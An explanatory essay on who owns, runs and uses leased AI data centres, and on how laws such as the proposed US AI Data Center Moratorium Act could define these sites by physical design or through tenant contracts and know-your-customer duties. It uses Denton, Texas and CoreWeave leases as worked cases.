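# Checking what tenants run in leased AI data centres

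## Who owns, runs and uses a leased data centre

A data centre is a building that houses many computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Some companies build data centres for their own machines, but many lease them. A leased AI data centre often involves four parties: a landlord that owns the building, an operator that runs its power, cooling and security, a tenant that installs the computers, and a customer that rents time on them. One company can hold two of these roles, and another party may own the land.

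A machine's *workload* is the computing work it does, such as training an AI model, answering users' questions, processing card payments or simulating the weather. Laws on electricity, planning, exports and AI safety can give an authority a reason to ask which workloads a building runs. The landlord is easiest to find but usually knows least about the computing, while the customer at the far end of the chain knows most. Workloads can also change while the building stays the same. In a letter to three US senators who had asked about data centres and electricity, Google (2026) wrote that whether a given site does AI processing or something else changes over time.

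### Racks, chips and cooling

The computers stand in racks, which are metal cabinets roughly two metres tall. Engineers describe a rack by its *rack density*, the electrical power it receives in kilowatts. One kilowatt runs a small electric heater, and a thousand kilowatts make a megawatt. Core Scientific's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of a US company that builds and runs data centres, puts ordinary business and cloud computing at about 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack. It puts AI and other high-performance computing, such as scientific and engineering simulation, at 50 kilowatts or more per rack, and increasingly above 100. One megawatt can therefore power 125 racks at 8 kilowatts each, or ten racks at 100 kilowatts each.

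The densest racks hold *accelerators*, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI and some scientific computing need. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Microsoft told the same senators that the power each GPU draws has grown about 3.5 times in five years, and that AI depends on GPUs for both training and inference. *Training* is the computation that produces or changes a model, and *inference* is running a finished model to produce answers or actions.

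Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. Air cooling removes it with fans that push cool air through the racks. Liquid cooling brings liquid to the chips or immerses the computers in it, and removes far more heat from a small space than air cooling does. According to Core Scientific, air-cooled designs often cannot support AI and other high-performance computing, and new buildings increasingly use liquid cooling, alone or combined with air cooling.

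Cooling and electrical losses add to a site's power consumption. The industry measures this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power the whole site draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. Equinix, one of the largest data-centre companies, told the senators that the industry average was 1.56 for 2024 and that its own sites averaged 1.39. Google's figure was 1.09. Core Scientific gives two totals for its portfolio, about 1,400 megawatts of supply from utilities and about 920 megawatts that customers can lease. A law that sets a limit in megawatts needs to state which of the two it limits.

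### Shells, halls and single racks

The most basic lease covers a *powered shell*, a building with a grid connection and fibre-optic lines. The tenant fits out the interior, including the cooling, and in effect becomes its own operator. In *colocation*, the operator supplies space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own computers. Wholesale colocation customers take a suite, a hall or an entire building. For these customers, Core Scientific describes initial terms of ten years or more and capacities from several megawatts to hundreds. Retail colocation customers take less space, sometimes only a few racks.

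Colocation contracts deal much more with power than with computing. *Activating the Colo Model*, a guide to these agreements by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises the parties to settle how much power the customer's equipment gets, whether the customer pays for reserved capacity or actual use, and whether it may raise its power density later. An operator therefore knows how many kilowatts each customer may draw, and often how many it does draw. The customer keeps control of its machines, and any right the operator has to inspect them depends on what the two negotiate.

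Leases also differ in who pays the electricity bill. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays almost all running costs, including power, maintenance, taxes and insurance. Under a modified gross lease, the operator pays some of the building's costs and bills the tenant separately for power. Both often include take-or-pay terms, which require the tenant to pay for its full capacity even when its machines are idle. A lease for 100 megawatts is therefore good evidence of how much power the tenant may draw, but only weak evidence of its actual use.

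Equinix runs two kinds of data centre. More than 250 of its roughly 270 sites are colocation sites, each of which may hold hundreds of customers. Those in the United States average about 10 megawatts, and none exceeds 35. If 200 customers shared 10 megawatts equally, each would have 50 kilowatts, enough for six ordinary racks or half of one dense AI rack. The company's other sites, which it calls xScale, have one customer or a handful, typically cloud companies, and each customer may lease tens or even hundreds of megawatts.

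Equinix considers its colocation sites ideal for inference, which benefits from being close to users, and its xScale sites particularly well suited to training. But some colocation customers also train models, and no Equinix site now in operation hosts only AI. An authority that wanted to know what workloads an xScale site runs would have very few tenants to ask, each with an enormous amount of computing. At a colocation site, it would have to find a few AI users among many other tenants, such as hospitals, payment companies and emergency call centres.

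### What each party can see

The table shows what each party can normally observe when the tenant rents its computers out to others. If the tenant uses the computers itself, as a bank does, the last two rows merge. *Telemetry* means chips' and servers' readings of their own power draw, temperature and activity.

| Party | Building plans | Electricity meter | Hardware | Software | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
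| Landlord | All | Only if it holds the account with the utility | Little | Nothing | Nothing |
| Operator | All | The whole site, and usually each tenant's supply | The racks from outside, with their power and heat | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tenant | Its own halls | Its own supply | Everything | Its own management software and telemetry | Nothing, unless the customer uses the tenant's hosted tools |
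| Tenant's customer | Nothing | Nothing | The machines it rents, over a network | Everything it runs | Everything |

Leasing affects who holds the electricity contract and who controls equipment on site. CoreWeave, a US company that rents out GPUs, told the senators that for most of its American capacity the data-centre operator holds the agreement with the utility. The utility's records for those sites are therefore in the operator's name. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, whether the company controls equipment such as generators and fuel tanks in leased buildings depends on the lease and the number of tenants.

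CoreWeave is a *compute provider*, a company that rents out computing time on machines it controls. A provider that specialises in AI is called a *neocloud*. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave ran 43 data centres with more than 850 megawatts of active power, and it counts nine of the ten leading model developers among its users. Its management software tracks GPUs, network and storage in real time, so it can tell how hard a GPU is working without reading the program that runs on it. Separate chips keep customers' workloads apart. CoreWeave also sells tools for training, tracking and serving models, and customers that use them place much more of their work on CoreWeave's own software.

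### One chain in Denton, Texas

Public records let an outsider trace most of the chain from landowner to user at one site in Denton, a city north of Dallas. In November 2024 the city council approved changes to its land leases and power contracts with Core Scientific. The City of Denton (2024) agreed to lease the company 78.85 acres and expected Core Scientific's "hosted tenant", which it did not name, to install computing for AI. The city's own utility, Denton Municipal Electric, has 394 megawatts of capacity for the site, so the landowner also meters the site's electricity use.

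The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) describes a $635 million project to convert bitcoin-mining buildings into data centres and add an office, covering 478,685 square feet. The description of the work does not mention AI. Core Scientific disclosed more when it announced a $1.2 billion expansion at Denton to house Nvidia GPUs for CoreWeave. Its chief executive called the result one of the largest GPU supercomputers in North America. Across all its sites, the company has leased CoreWeave about 590 megawatts.

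Texas also keeps a register of data centres that qualify for a tax exemption, with columns for owner, occupant and operator. In the Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas*, the owner column for Denton is empty. The entry lists CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co V LLC, a CoreWeave subsidiary, as the occupant and Core Scientific and CoreWeave as the operators, but it doesn't list an AI developer.

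There is less evidence about who uses the site. The Energy Mag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that CoreWeave planned to lease the capacity to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres through satellite images and company disclosures, lists the user as "OpenAI (likely)". Its sources include the same Wall Street Journal report, so it is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI estimates that by July 2026 the site had 262 megawatts of computers in operation, equivalent to about 253,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. An outsider can establish the site's size, its tenant and the general type of its machines with fair confidence, but its user with rather less. None of these records shows whether the machines were training a model or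 serving one on any given day.

Other entries in the Texas register differ in how much of the chain from owner to user they show. The Barber Lake entry lists a subsidiary of the former bitcoin miner Cipher as owner, the compute provider Fluidstack as operator, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as occupant. The Beacon Point 1 entry lists Beacon Point DC, LLC as occupant, operator and one of the owners. The site's developer, Hut 8, announced in May 2026 that it had leased out its Beacon Point facility for at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, but it declined to name the tenant, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026).

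Financing can add another company to the chain between a data centre's owner and its users. Applied Digital leases 100 and 150 megawatts to CoreWeave in two data centres at Ellendale, North Dakota. To reassure lenders, it rewrote those leases so that the formal tenant is a CoreWeave subsidiary with a better credit rating, with CoreWeave as guarantor. A regulator who read only the lease would need to know that the subsidiary belongs to CoreWeave.

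### Three questions a rule may ask

Authorities want this information for different reasons. Those responsible for electricity worry about supply and who pays for new power lines. A town considering a moratorium on new AI data centres must be able to tell them from the ones that serve its hospital. Export controls restrict who may use advanced chips, and CoreWeave warns investors that changes to these controls could limit which customers it can serve. AI-safety rules target the developers of the most powerful models. These purposes raise three separate questions about a workload, and answering one does not answer the others.

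A moratorium, tax or tariff aimed at AI would depend on knowing whether a tenant is running AI. Accelerators are one sign of it, but they also run simulations of aircraft, weather and molecules. Core Scientific groups AI and other high-performance computing into one line of business.

Rules about creating new models need to separate training from inference, but the same machines can do both. CoreWeave advertises its infrastructure as "fungible" between the two, and its customers can move capacity between them as their needs change. One of its products runs both on a single cluster of computers.

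Whether a threshold has been crossed depends on what the rule counts. Texas's Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, applies to customers with loads above 75 megawatts at a single site, which a meter is enough to establish. These customers must contribute to the cost of their grid connection and be able to switch to backup power or cut their load in an emergency. AI-safety rules tend to count computing operations instead. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

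The two kinds of threshold can give opposite answers for the same tenant. Epoch AI puts Denton's capacity at about 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second, in the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips handle fastest. At that speed the whole site would perform 10²⁵ operations in

10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10²⁰) = 20,000 seconds,

or about five and a half hours. One hundredth of the site, with less than 3 megawatts of computers, would need 23 days. Real training runs reach only part of the chips' top speed, so the true times would be longer, perhaps several times longer. Even so, a tenant far too small to interest an electricity regulator could train a model that the AI Act covers.

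### An invented building

In a hypothetical example, one company owns a building with 60 megawatts of power for computers, a second runs its power and cooling, and three tenants share it.

A compute provider has 30 megawatts of liquid-cooled accelerators, which it rents to AI developers, some of whom train models while others run finished ones. An engineering firm has 15 megawatts of liquid-cooled machines that simulate airflow and car crashes, in 375 racks of 40 kilowatts each. A bank has the remaining 15 megawatts, in 1,875 racks of air-cooled servers at 8 kilowatts per rack. Banks do lease space on this scale. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts register lists Wells Fargo as the sole occupant of two data centres, in Garland and Lewisville.

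The site draws more than 60 megawatts from the grid. With a PUE of 1.10, which CoreWeave says some of its partners' buildings achieve, it would draw 66 megawatts. With Equinix's average of 1.39, it would draw about 83. In Texas, its cooling and electrical losses would then put it over the 75-megawatt threshold, regardless of what its tenants compute.

At first, AI uses half of the power that goes to computers, all of it in the compute provider's halls. Later the bank replaces some of its servers with machines for AI inference. The new racks are still cooled by air and draw 15 kilowatts each, the top of the range that Core Scientific gives for ordinary computing. The bank's total stays within its 15 megawatts, and nobody files a new building plan. The operator notices that some racks draw nearly twice as much power as before, but only the bank knows that AI now uses more than half of the computers'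 power.

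## The view that AI data centres should be defined by how they are built

A regulator who could not see what the bank's servers run could instead judge the building by how much power it draws, how much of that power one rack can receive, and how it removes heat. A building feature that a law treats as a sign of the workload is called a *physical proxy*.

### Why judge a building by its design

The main argument for physical proxies is that a planning authority has to decide about a data centre before the building holds any computers, and often before the developer has a tenant or will name one. Denton's council approved its lease with Core Scientific without naming the company that would install the AI hardware. At that stage there is no workload to report or measure. But engineers have already settled the size of the grid connection, the wiring to the racks and the route of the cooling pipes.

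Developers describe much of how a data centre is built when they apply for a permit, and outsiders can check it. In August 2026 a Utah committee heard one such definition, the Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026), which adds the power a site has contracted to buy to the rated output of its own generators. The utility has a copy of the contract, and an inspector can look at the generators. These checks don't require logging in to a machine or reading a customer's data, which matters when a bank or a hospital shares the building with AI developers.

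A physical test also applies regardless of what an owner calls a site. *High Demand Facilities Zoning Ordinance Language* (2026), a draft for Michigan communities, regulates sites as "High Resource Demand Facilities" based on their cooling, generators and demand for power or water. Even a warehouse can qualify if its equipment makes it substantially similar to a data centre. The Texas description of the Denton project never mentioned AI, but a test of electrical capacity would have covered the project. A physical test is also slow to evade, because rewiring and replumbing a hall usually takes months of visible construction, whereas a tenant can change its software in minutes.

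Advocates use rack density to distinguish AI data centres from others. A board paper from Howell Township, also in Michigan, puts ordinary racks at only 5 to 10 kilowatts and treats AI data centres as a separate, purpose-built type of facility. The distinction is imperfect, since engineering simulation also needs dense racks and liquid cooling.

### The federal moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would apply a physical test nationally. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it as S. 4214 on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced H.R. 9442, which has the same definition, on 24 June with nine original cosponsors. The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including projects already under way, until Congress passed laws that expressly ended the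 moratorium, provided for federal review of AI products before release, spread AI's economic gains to workers, and protected communities from higher bills and environmental harm.

In the press release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), the sponsors said they want to slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight". Ocasio-Cortez objected to AI surveillance, sexual deepfakes, and construction that she said would "inflate electric bills in communities across the country". At a press conference in November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine said data centres were "straining our grid" and "dirtying our air and water", according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

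These reasons call for different definitions. Someone who fears dangerous AI wants a definition that covers even a small building if it trains a powerful model, while someone who objects to bills, water use and noise wants one that covers every large data centre, whether or not it runs AI. The *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Now Institute, recommends a federal moratorium and aims mainly to stop or slow large data centres in general.

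Neither bill had left committee by the end of August 2026. LegiScan's *US SB4214* showed the Senate bill in the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee with Sanders as its only sponsor, and PolicySoup's *S. 4214 (119th) Congressional Activities* listed no hearings or amendments. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee. The senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, Frank Pallone, supports a national moratorium, according to a campaign page, Food & Water Watch's *Congress: No New Data Centers!*

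The November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers, improved the bill's prospects. Times Republican reported that on 17 November current and incoming House members urged its passage. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, also called for a moratorium that month. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

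### Two tests joined by "or"

The definition covers the buildings, equipment and other stationary items, including server racks, on one site or on connected sites. They must have a common owner or operator, and they must meet either a *use test* or a *design test*. In outline, a site is an AI data centre if it has

common ownership or operation, AND
(AI use "at scale", OR (more than 20 megawatts, AND (20 kilowatts to a single rack, OR liquid cooling))).

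Because "or" joins the two tests, a site needs to meet only one. A site with low-density racks and air cooling still counts if its tenants run AI at scale. A large site with dense racks counts even if its owner can prove that nobody there runs AI and that the machines are used for something else, such as weather simulation.

The use test covers both "development" and "operation" of models, so nobody needs to separate training from inference. But the bill does not define "at scale". It gives no number of accelerators, computing operations or users, and no share of the building that AI must occupy. It also sets no minimum power for this test, so a site of a few megawatts could qualify.

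The use test also has a timing problem. It applies to sites that "are used" for AI, and a building that has not been built is not yet used for anything. The design test's wording, "designed or equipped", suits building plans much better. Whether the bill covers a new building would therefore depend mostly on the design test. The use test would matter mainly when the owner of a site that already runs AI wanted to upgrade it. The bill does not define "upgrading" either. Replacing servers might count, because the definition includes racks, but changing only the software probably would not.

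The 20-megawatt condition appears to apply to the whole site, including cooling. At the average overhead that Equinix reports, a site with about 14 megawatts of computers would reach it. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) puts the average US data centre at 40 megawatts in 2025 and cites a forecast of 60 by 2028. A company's own data centre typically has only 5 to 10. The power condition would thus exclude many small sites, but most large new ones would exceed it, so the rack and cooling conditions would have to distinguish AI data centres from the others.

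### One rack or many

A site above 20 megawatts meets the rack condition if its owner has designed or equipped it to deliver 20 kilowatts or more "to a single server rack". Read literally, this condition requires only one such rack. A colocation site with 3,000 ordinary racks at 8 kilowatts each draws 24 megawatts for its computers. If its operator added one rack position with a 20-kilowatt supply, perhaps for a university's simulation machine, the whole site would count as an AI data centre, although that rack would use less than a thousandth of the power.

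A court might instead read "a single server rack" as a unit of measurement, so that the condition refers to the design density of the whole site. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, supports this reading because it describes sites that "use" high-performance server racks, in the plural, or liquid cooling systems. But the summary is not law, and the bill itself defines sites by what they can do rather than what they do. If the definition depended on use, an owner could avoid it by leaving the dense racks empty until the moratorium ended. Congress could keep this protection and remove the ambiguity by requiring that a stated share of the site's power go to dense racks.

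The bill's cooling condition also sets no minimum number of liquid-cooled machines. It covers systems that circulate liquid to individual components or submerge the hardware, so chilled water that only cools the air in a room does not count.

### One site, several owners

The definition requires that the buildings and equipment be "owned or operated by the same entity" or by companies under common control. A company that owns its building, cooling and computers easily meets this condition, but in a leased data centre these often belong to different companies. The bill addresses this in one phrase, which applies the condition "regardless of whether the site is a single-occupant or multi-occupant facility".

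On a broad reading, whoever runs the shared power and cooling operates the whole site, including the tenants' racks. This is the more natural reading, since the phrase about multi-occupant sites would otherwise have little effect. But a tenant's lawyer could argue that the operator neither owns nor operates the tenant's computers. Each tenant's equipment would then be a separate group and would have to exceed 20 megawatts by itself to meet the design test. Ten unrelated tenants with 15 megawatts each could fill a 150-megawatt building without any of them meeting it. The operator's own wiring and cooling might still meet the test, so the moratorium could stop work on the building while tenants continued to replace their machines.

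This argument would help the companies involved more in a powered shell, where tenants install the racks and cooling themselves. If the law counted each company's equipment separately, neither the landlord nor any small tenant would meet the definition, because the landlord would have no dense racks and each tenant would have too few megawatts.

Under the federal bill's ownership condition, two unrelated companies with 15-megawatt buildings on adjacent plots would have two separate sites, even if they shared a substation. Mercer County, ND's *Data Center Ordinance* (2026) instead treats sites that share infrastructure as one project "regardless of ownership". The Utah proposal is closer to the federal bill, since it requires common ownership or operation as well as shared electrical, cooling or network systems.

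### What officials could find out

The bill would let the Secretary of Energy

- issue subpoenas,
- put written questions to companies,
- inspect sites, and
- make future permits conditional on compliance.

These powers extend to information about the moratorium, so the Secretary could ask an operator or a tenant whether it runs AI at scale, though the operator may not know. The bill contains no penalty for false answers or for building during the moratorium. It also does not specify which permits the Secretary could condition, and local governments issue most building permits.

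Every quarter, the Secretary would publish a report covering each AI data centre. It would have to include each site's energy and water use, greenhouse gas emissions, wastewater and heat, cooling chemicals, noise, wages, jobs, certain agreements, and a certificate that the site has used no subsidies. It would also list the "financial vehicles" involved in running the site, which might expose subsidiaries like the one that holds CoreWeave's leases in North Dakota. The report would not have to include workloads, tenants' names, the number of accelerators, or rack density, even though the definition depends on rack density. The Secretary could add any of these, because the required contents are a minimum.

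A separate part of the bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres in countries without comparable laws. That part uses the term "artificial intelligence data center", but the bill's definition applies only to the section on the moratorium. Exporters would have to work out whether the 20-kilowatt and 20-megawatt figures also applied to a customer's building abroad.

### The bill applied to the invented building

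If ownership is read broadly, the invented building is an AI data centre from the start. It draws at least 66 megawatts, the engineering firm's racks receive 40 kilowatts each, and two of the three tenants use liquid cooling. The bank's halls are part of the same site, so the building's legal status stays the same when the bank installs machines for inference, but this may count as a forbidden upgrade. Installing new servers for card payments might count as one too.

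Changing the tenants shows where the tests give different results. The buildings in the table suit only the tenants named and have no spare capacity for denser racks.

| Tenants | Power for computers | Share used for AI | Design test | Use test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute provider, engineering firm and bank | 60 MW | Half | Met | Almost certainly met |
| Engineering firm and bank, before the bank adopts AI | 30 MW | None | Met | Not met |
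| Several banks running AI inference in air-cooled racks of 15 kW | 60 MW | All | Not met | Probably met |
| One developer training models in liquid-cooled racks | 15 MW | All | Not met if the PUE is 1.10 | Depends on "at scale" |

Under a definition based on how a data centre is built, the engineering firm and the bank would count as having an AI data centre even though it runs no AI. This is an error for a regulator concerned only with AI, but not for someone who wants to stop all large data centres. Representative Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, demanded "a nationwide moratorium on data centers" in November without limiting it to AI.

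The banks in the third row could fill 4,000 racks with inference machines and still fall outside the design test. Only the use test would cover them, and applying it would require someone to find out what the machines compute, which a physical definition was supposed to make unnecessary.

The small training site is an equally difficult case. With a PUE of 1.10, it draws 16.5 megawatts and falls below the threshold, but with Equinix's average overhead the same computers would bring the site's total to almost 21 megawatts. If the computers matched Denton's computing power per megawatt, they could perform the 10²⁵ operations that concern European regulators in about four days at top speed. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* warns that definitions based on resource use can create a loophole for operators that become more efficient or move their resource use elsewhere.

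If the law counted each tenant separately, the original building's classification would match its actual workloads more closely. The compute provider's 30 megawatts would meet the design test, and the engineering firm and the bank, with 15 each, would not. But the closer match would be a coincidence, because an engineering firm with 25 megawatts of the same machines would also meet the test.

### Other thresholds

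State and local rules more often define data centres in general and sort them by total power or floor area. The American Planning Association's *Spotlight on Zoning Practice* recommends that local governments give data centres their own category in zoning law, then distinguish between them by floor area, energy demand or water demand. Rush County, Indiana (2026) uses both floor area and power. A California bill in Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* uses density, but measures it per square foot of floor rather than per rack.

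Moratorium bills vary even more. The Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026) reports that Maine's bill, which was vetoed, had a 20-megawatt threshold, and that bills in Georgia and Maryland had no size threshold. Summit, New Jersey, adopted a ban on AI data centres in June 2026 after a long argument over the ban's 20-megawatt threshold, according to Govly's *Summit Council Meeting* (2026).

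| Rule or proposal | What it covers | Physical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill | AI data centres | More than 20 MW, with 20 kW to a rack or liquid cooling |
| Maine's bill, in the Rockefeller Institute's list | Data centres | 20 MW |
| Summit's ban | AI data centres | 20 MW |
| Utah Legislature proposal | Data centres, in two classes | 10 MW and 100 MW |
| Mercer County, ND | Data centres and cryptocurrency mines, in two classes | 10 to 50 MW, and more than 51 MW |
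| *High Demand Facilities Zoning Ordinance Language* | Any site with heavy cooling or power equipment | More than 10 MW, or high water use, sewage or hazardous materials |
| Rush County | Data centres, in tiers | 5 MW and/or 50,000 square feet |
| California bill, in Caltech's collection | Rooms used mainly for computing | More than 10 kW and 20 watts per square foot |

In the table, only the federal bill sets a threshold in kilowatts per rack. The California figures are so low that two ordinary racks in a 500-square-foot room would exceed both, so they suit a rule about data centres in general but cannot distinguish AI data centres from others. Small drafting choices also affect how sites are classified. A site of 50.5 megawatts fits neither of Mercer County's classes. In Rush County, the "and/or" could place a compact building with a very large power supply in the lowest tier, because its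 floor area is under 50,000 square feet.

In Summit, the residents' petition *Strengthen Summit, NJ AI Data Center Ban!* (2026) asked the council to remove the threshold and ban AI data centres of every size. Another petition, *Prevent AI Data Centers in Beautiful Summit, NJ*, argued that this would not affect hospitals, schools or office server rooms, because the city's rules put those in a separate category called "Computer Center". Utah's proposal similarly excludes sites whose computers support some other main business. Such exemptions protect ordinary users better than a power threshold does, but applying them again requires knowing what the computers are for.

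The purpose of a definition also affects how companies respond to it. A 2026 New Jersey bill on the energy supply of AI data centres takes its definition from the state's *Next New Jersey Program Act* (2024), which offers tax credits. A developer would want to meet that definition to get the credit, but to avoid it to escape the bill's duties.

Liquid cooling creates a similar conflict. The Illinois General Assembly's *Data Center Heating and Cooling Act*, a bill that would take effect in 2027, would require it in every new data centre of 20 megawatts or more. If Congress also passed the moratorium bill, practically every new Illinois data centre of that size would count as an AI data centre, whatever its tenants ran. MeriTalk's *Senators Back Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* (2025) reported that two US senators have proposed promoting liquid cooling to save energy and water, but the moratorium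 bill would give developers a reason to avoid it. A company that used only air cooling and kept every rack below 20 kilowatts would stay outside the design test, even though liquid cooling, as Scott notes, is much more energy-efficient.

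## The view that operators should be bound by contract to know their tenants' use

A developer can avoid a definition based on a building's physical features by changing the cooling. But anyone who puts computers in another company's building needs a contract, so a regulator could also work through contracts. It could require the building's owner or operator to ask what the tenant will run, record the answer, and act if it proves false. It could require compute providers to do the same for their own customers.

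### Why start with the contract

An operator that signs a contract with a tenant knows the tenant's name, or at least the name of its subsidiary. The operator usually also bills the tenant and can stop the service. An operator such as Equinix has hundreds of tenants at some sites, so an authority could reach many companies by regulating one. A contract can also reflect changes in use better than a building plan can, because it can require the tenant to report changes in its workload.

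*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) makes this case for compute providers. These companies charge for chips by the hour, so they can work out how much computing each customer has bought without reading its code or data. They can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas an exporter that has shipped a chip abroad can't take it back or decide who uses it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares compute providers with airlines, which must keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

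The argument is much weaker for a landlord or operator that supplies only space, power and cooling. If a tenant draws 10 megawatts for 30 days, the operator can record the 7,200 megawatt-hours, but it can't tell how many chips used the power or what they computed. A compute provider with the same 10 megawatts knows how many chips it has, which customer used each one, and for how long.

Sometimes the landlord is a public body. The City of Denton leases land to Core Scientific and supplies the site's electricity, so it could have made a workload declaration a condition of the lease. Texas Tech University leases land to Fermi, a company planning a data-centre campus near Amarillo. Fermi's *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025) has sections on the use of the premises, the landlord's right of entry and restrictions on transfer. A public landlord can get terms like these without a new statute if the developer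 accepts them.

### What tenants promise now

Leases filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission show that a tenant can have wide freedom to choose its workloads. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains its lease to CoreWeave for a building at Ellendale with six halls of 25 megawatts each. CoreWeave may install and run computer and communications equipment there and use the halls for "general datacenter use", but it needs the landlord's consent for any other use. Training a model, running one and simulating the weather are all permitted uses, so CoreWeave can switch between them without permission.

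Operators also issue house rules, but these deal mainly with conduct inside the building. Under STACK Infrastructure's *Lease Policies and Procedures Exhibit C* (2025), for example, tenants may take photographs only in their own space and must not interfere with their neighbours' equipment. Applied Digital would find it hard to add a workload declaration to its house rules, because it may change them for safety, cleanliness and good order, but not in a way that raises CoreWeave's costs or interferes with CoreWeave's permitted use. For most of the rules, a breach also doesn't count as a default.

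A more useful term for a regulator is CoreWeave's promise that its use of the halls will comply with all laws, including future ones. If North Dakota required tenants to declare their workloads, CoreWeave would owe that duty to its landlord as well as to the state, without renegotiating the lease. The promise also covers companies that place their own equipment in CoreWeave's halls. It probably doesn't cover customers that only rent CoreWeave's machines over a network, because the lease defines them separately and doesn't list them among the parties whose conduct CoreWeave is responsible for.

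Applied Digital also agreed not to do anything without CoreWeave's consent that would result in a law limiting the permitted use. A landlord bound by this term might hesitate to support a workload rule in public.

The lease also treats subtenants and colocation customers differently. Before CoreWeave sublets a hall, it must usually give the landlord the subtenant's name and finances and the main terms of the sublease, and obtain the landlord's consent. It needs no consent to let a customer bring in computers under a colocation agreement. The landlord could therefore know nothing about a colocation customer, even if it knows a great deal about a subtenant with identical machines.

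Some leases already pass a government's conditions on to the tenant. Rhodium's *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022), for a site in Temple, Texas, has sections on economic development requirements and on the requirements of the data-centre sales tax exemption. A duty to declare workloads could take a similar form. CoreWeave's lease at Ellendale also states that neither CoreWeave nor its owners are under US sanctions, so landlords are used to asking tenants some questions on a government's behalf.

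### What landlords may see and say

*Data Center Lease Considerations* (Bishop and Kuschel, 2026), a guide by two lawyers at Morgan Lewis, describes three ways to divide maintenance. The landlord may maintain everything except the tenant's property, or it may maintain the building and its systems while the tenant maintains its own space. In the third arrangement, the tenant maintains nearly everything, which often suits tenants who want to keep the landlord out once the shell is built. The landlord might then not see even how much power the racks use or how much heat they give off.

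Tenants may also hide their identity from the public and set conditions for disclosing it to third parties. In October 2025 Applied Digital announced a lease of 200 megawatts in North Dakota, worth $5 billion over about 15 years. Its chief executive could not name the tenant because of confidentiality terms, TechInformed reported. Hut 8 described its tenant at Beacon Point only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg Law. Both landlords know who their tenants are, so a law requiring them to tell a regulator in confidence would solve this problem without an inspection.

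Audit rights are common, but many of them protect the tenant. BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes tenants' rights to audit where their data is, and agreed procedures for handling requests from law enforcement. It treats the tenant as responsible for its own servers and AI models. A landlord may prefer this arrangement, because if it audited the tenant's computing, it could then have to act on what it learned.

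An operator is more likely to hear about a rise in rack density, because it may have to upgrade the wiring or cooling. BCLP describes clauses that let tenants move to much higher densities or to liquid cooling later, with an agreed way of sharing the cost. But a building designed for dense racks may not need an upgrade. At Ellendale, where the landlord maintains liquid cooling, CoreWeave doesn't need the landlord's consent for customary equipment changes that don't harm the building's systems.

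### What landlords can enforce

A landlord's strongest threat is to end the lease or cut the power, but the landlord may be unable or unwilling to do either quickly. If CoreWeave broke a workload term at Ellendale, Applied Digital would first have to give it written notice and time to correct the problem. CoreWeave would get longer if it had started on a correction and kept working on it. Bishop and Kuschel say that a landlord's right to terminate, even when the tenant is in default, is a major point of negotiation.

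CoreWeave may also take over the building's electricity contract if the utility agrees. Applied Digital would then have no further rights under that contract. An authority that relied on the landlord's bills to check the tenant's declarations would have to turn to the utility instead.

Money matters at least as much as these legal details. Hut 8's lease at Beacon Point is worth about $650 million a year on average. Few landlords would give up that much income over an inaccurate form, and their lenders would probably object. Bisnow's *Big Tech Holds The Aces*, a report from an earlier stage of the AI boom, quoted a lawyer who said that the largest tenants often supply the contract and that developers have to accept 80 per cent of it. Developers agree to this partly because a tenant with good credit helps them raise money. Some of Bisnow's speakers thought landlords were gaining bargaining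 power, but a landlord that demanded a workload audit could still lose the tenant to a competitor that didn't. A state law that applied to every landlord would remove that risk within the state.

### What a compute provider can enforce

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, signed in December 2023, gives CoreWeave more contractual rights than a typical landlord has. The agreement incorporates an *acceptable-use policy*, a provider's rules about what customers may do with its service, and Meta breaches the contract if it breaks the policy. Meta also promises that it has identified itself accurately, and it may not rent the service to anyone else without CoreWeave's written approval.

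CoreWeave may monitor how Meta uses the service and compile statistics from its logs, but those statistics must not identify Meta. It may not look at the data Meta stores or processes except to provide the service or comply with the law. If a law or a court requires CoreWeave to disclose confidential information, it may do so after trying to warn Meta. It may also suspend the service on a government's order.

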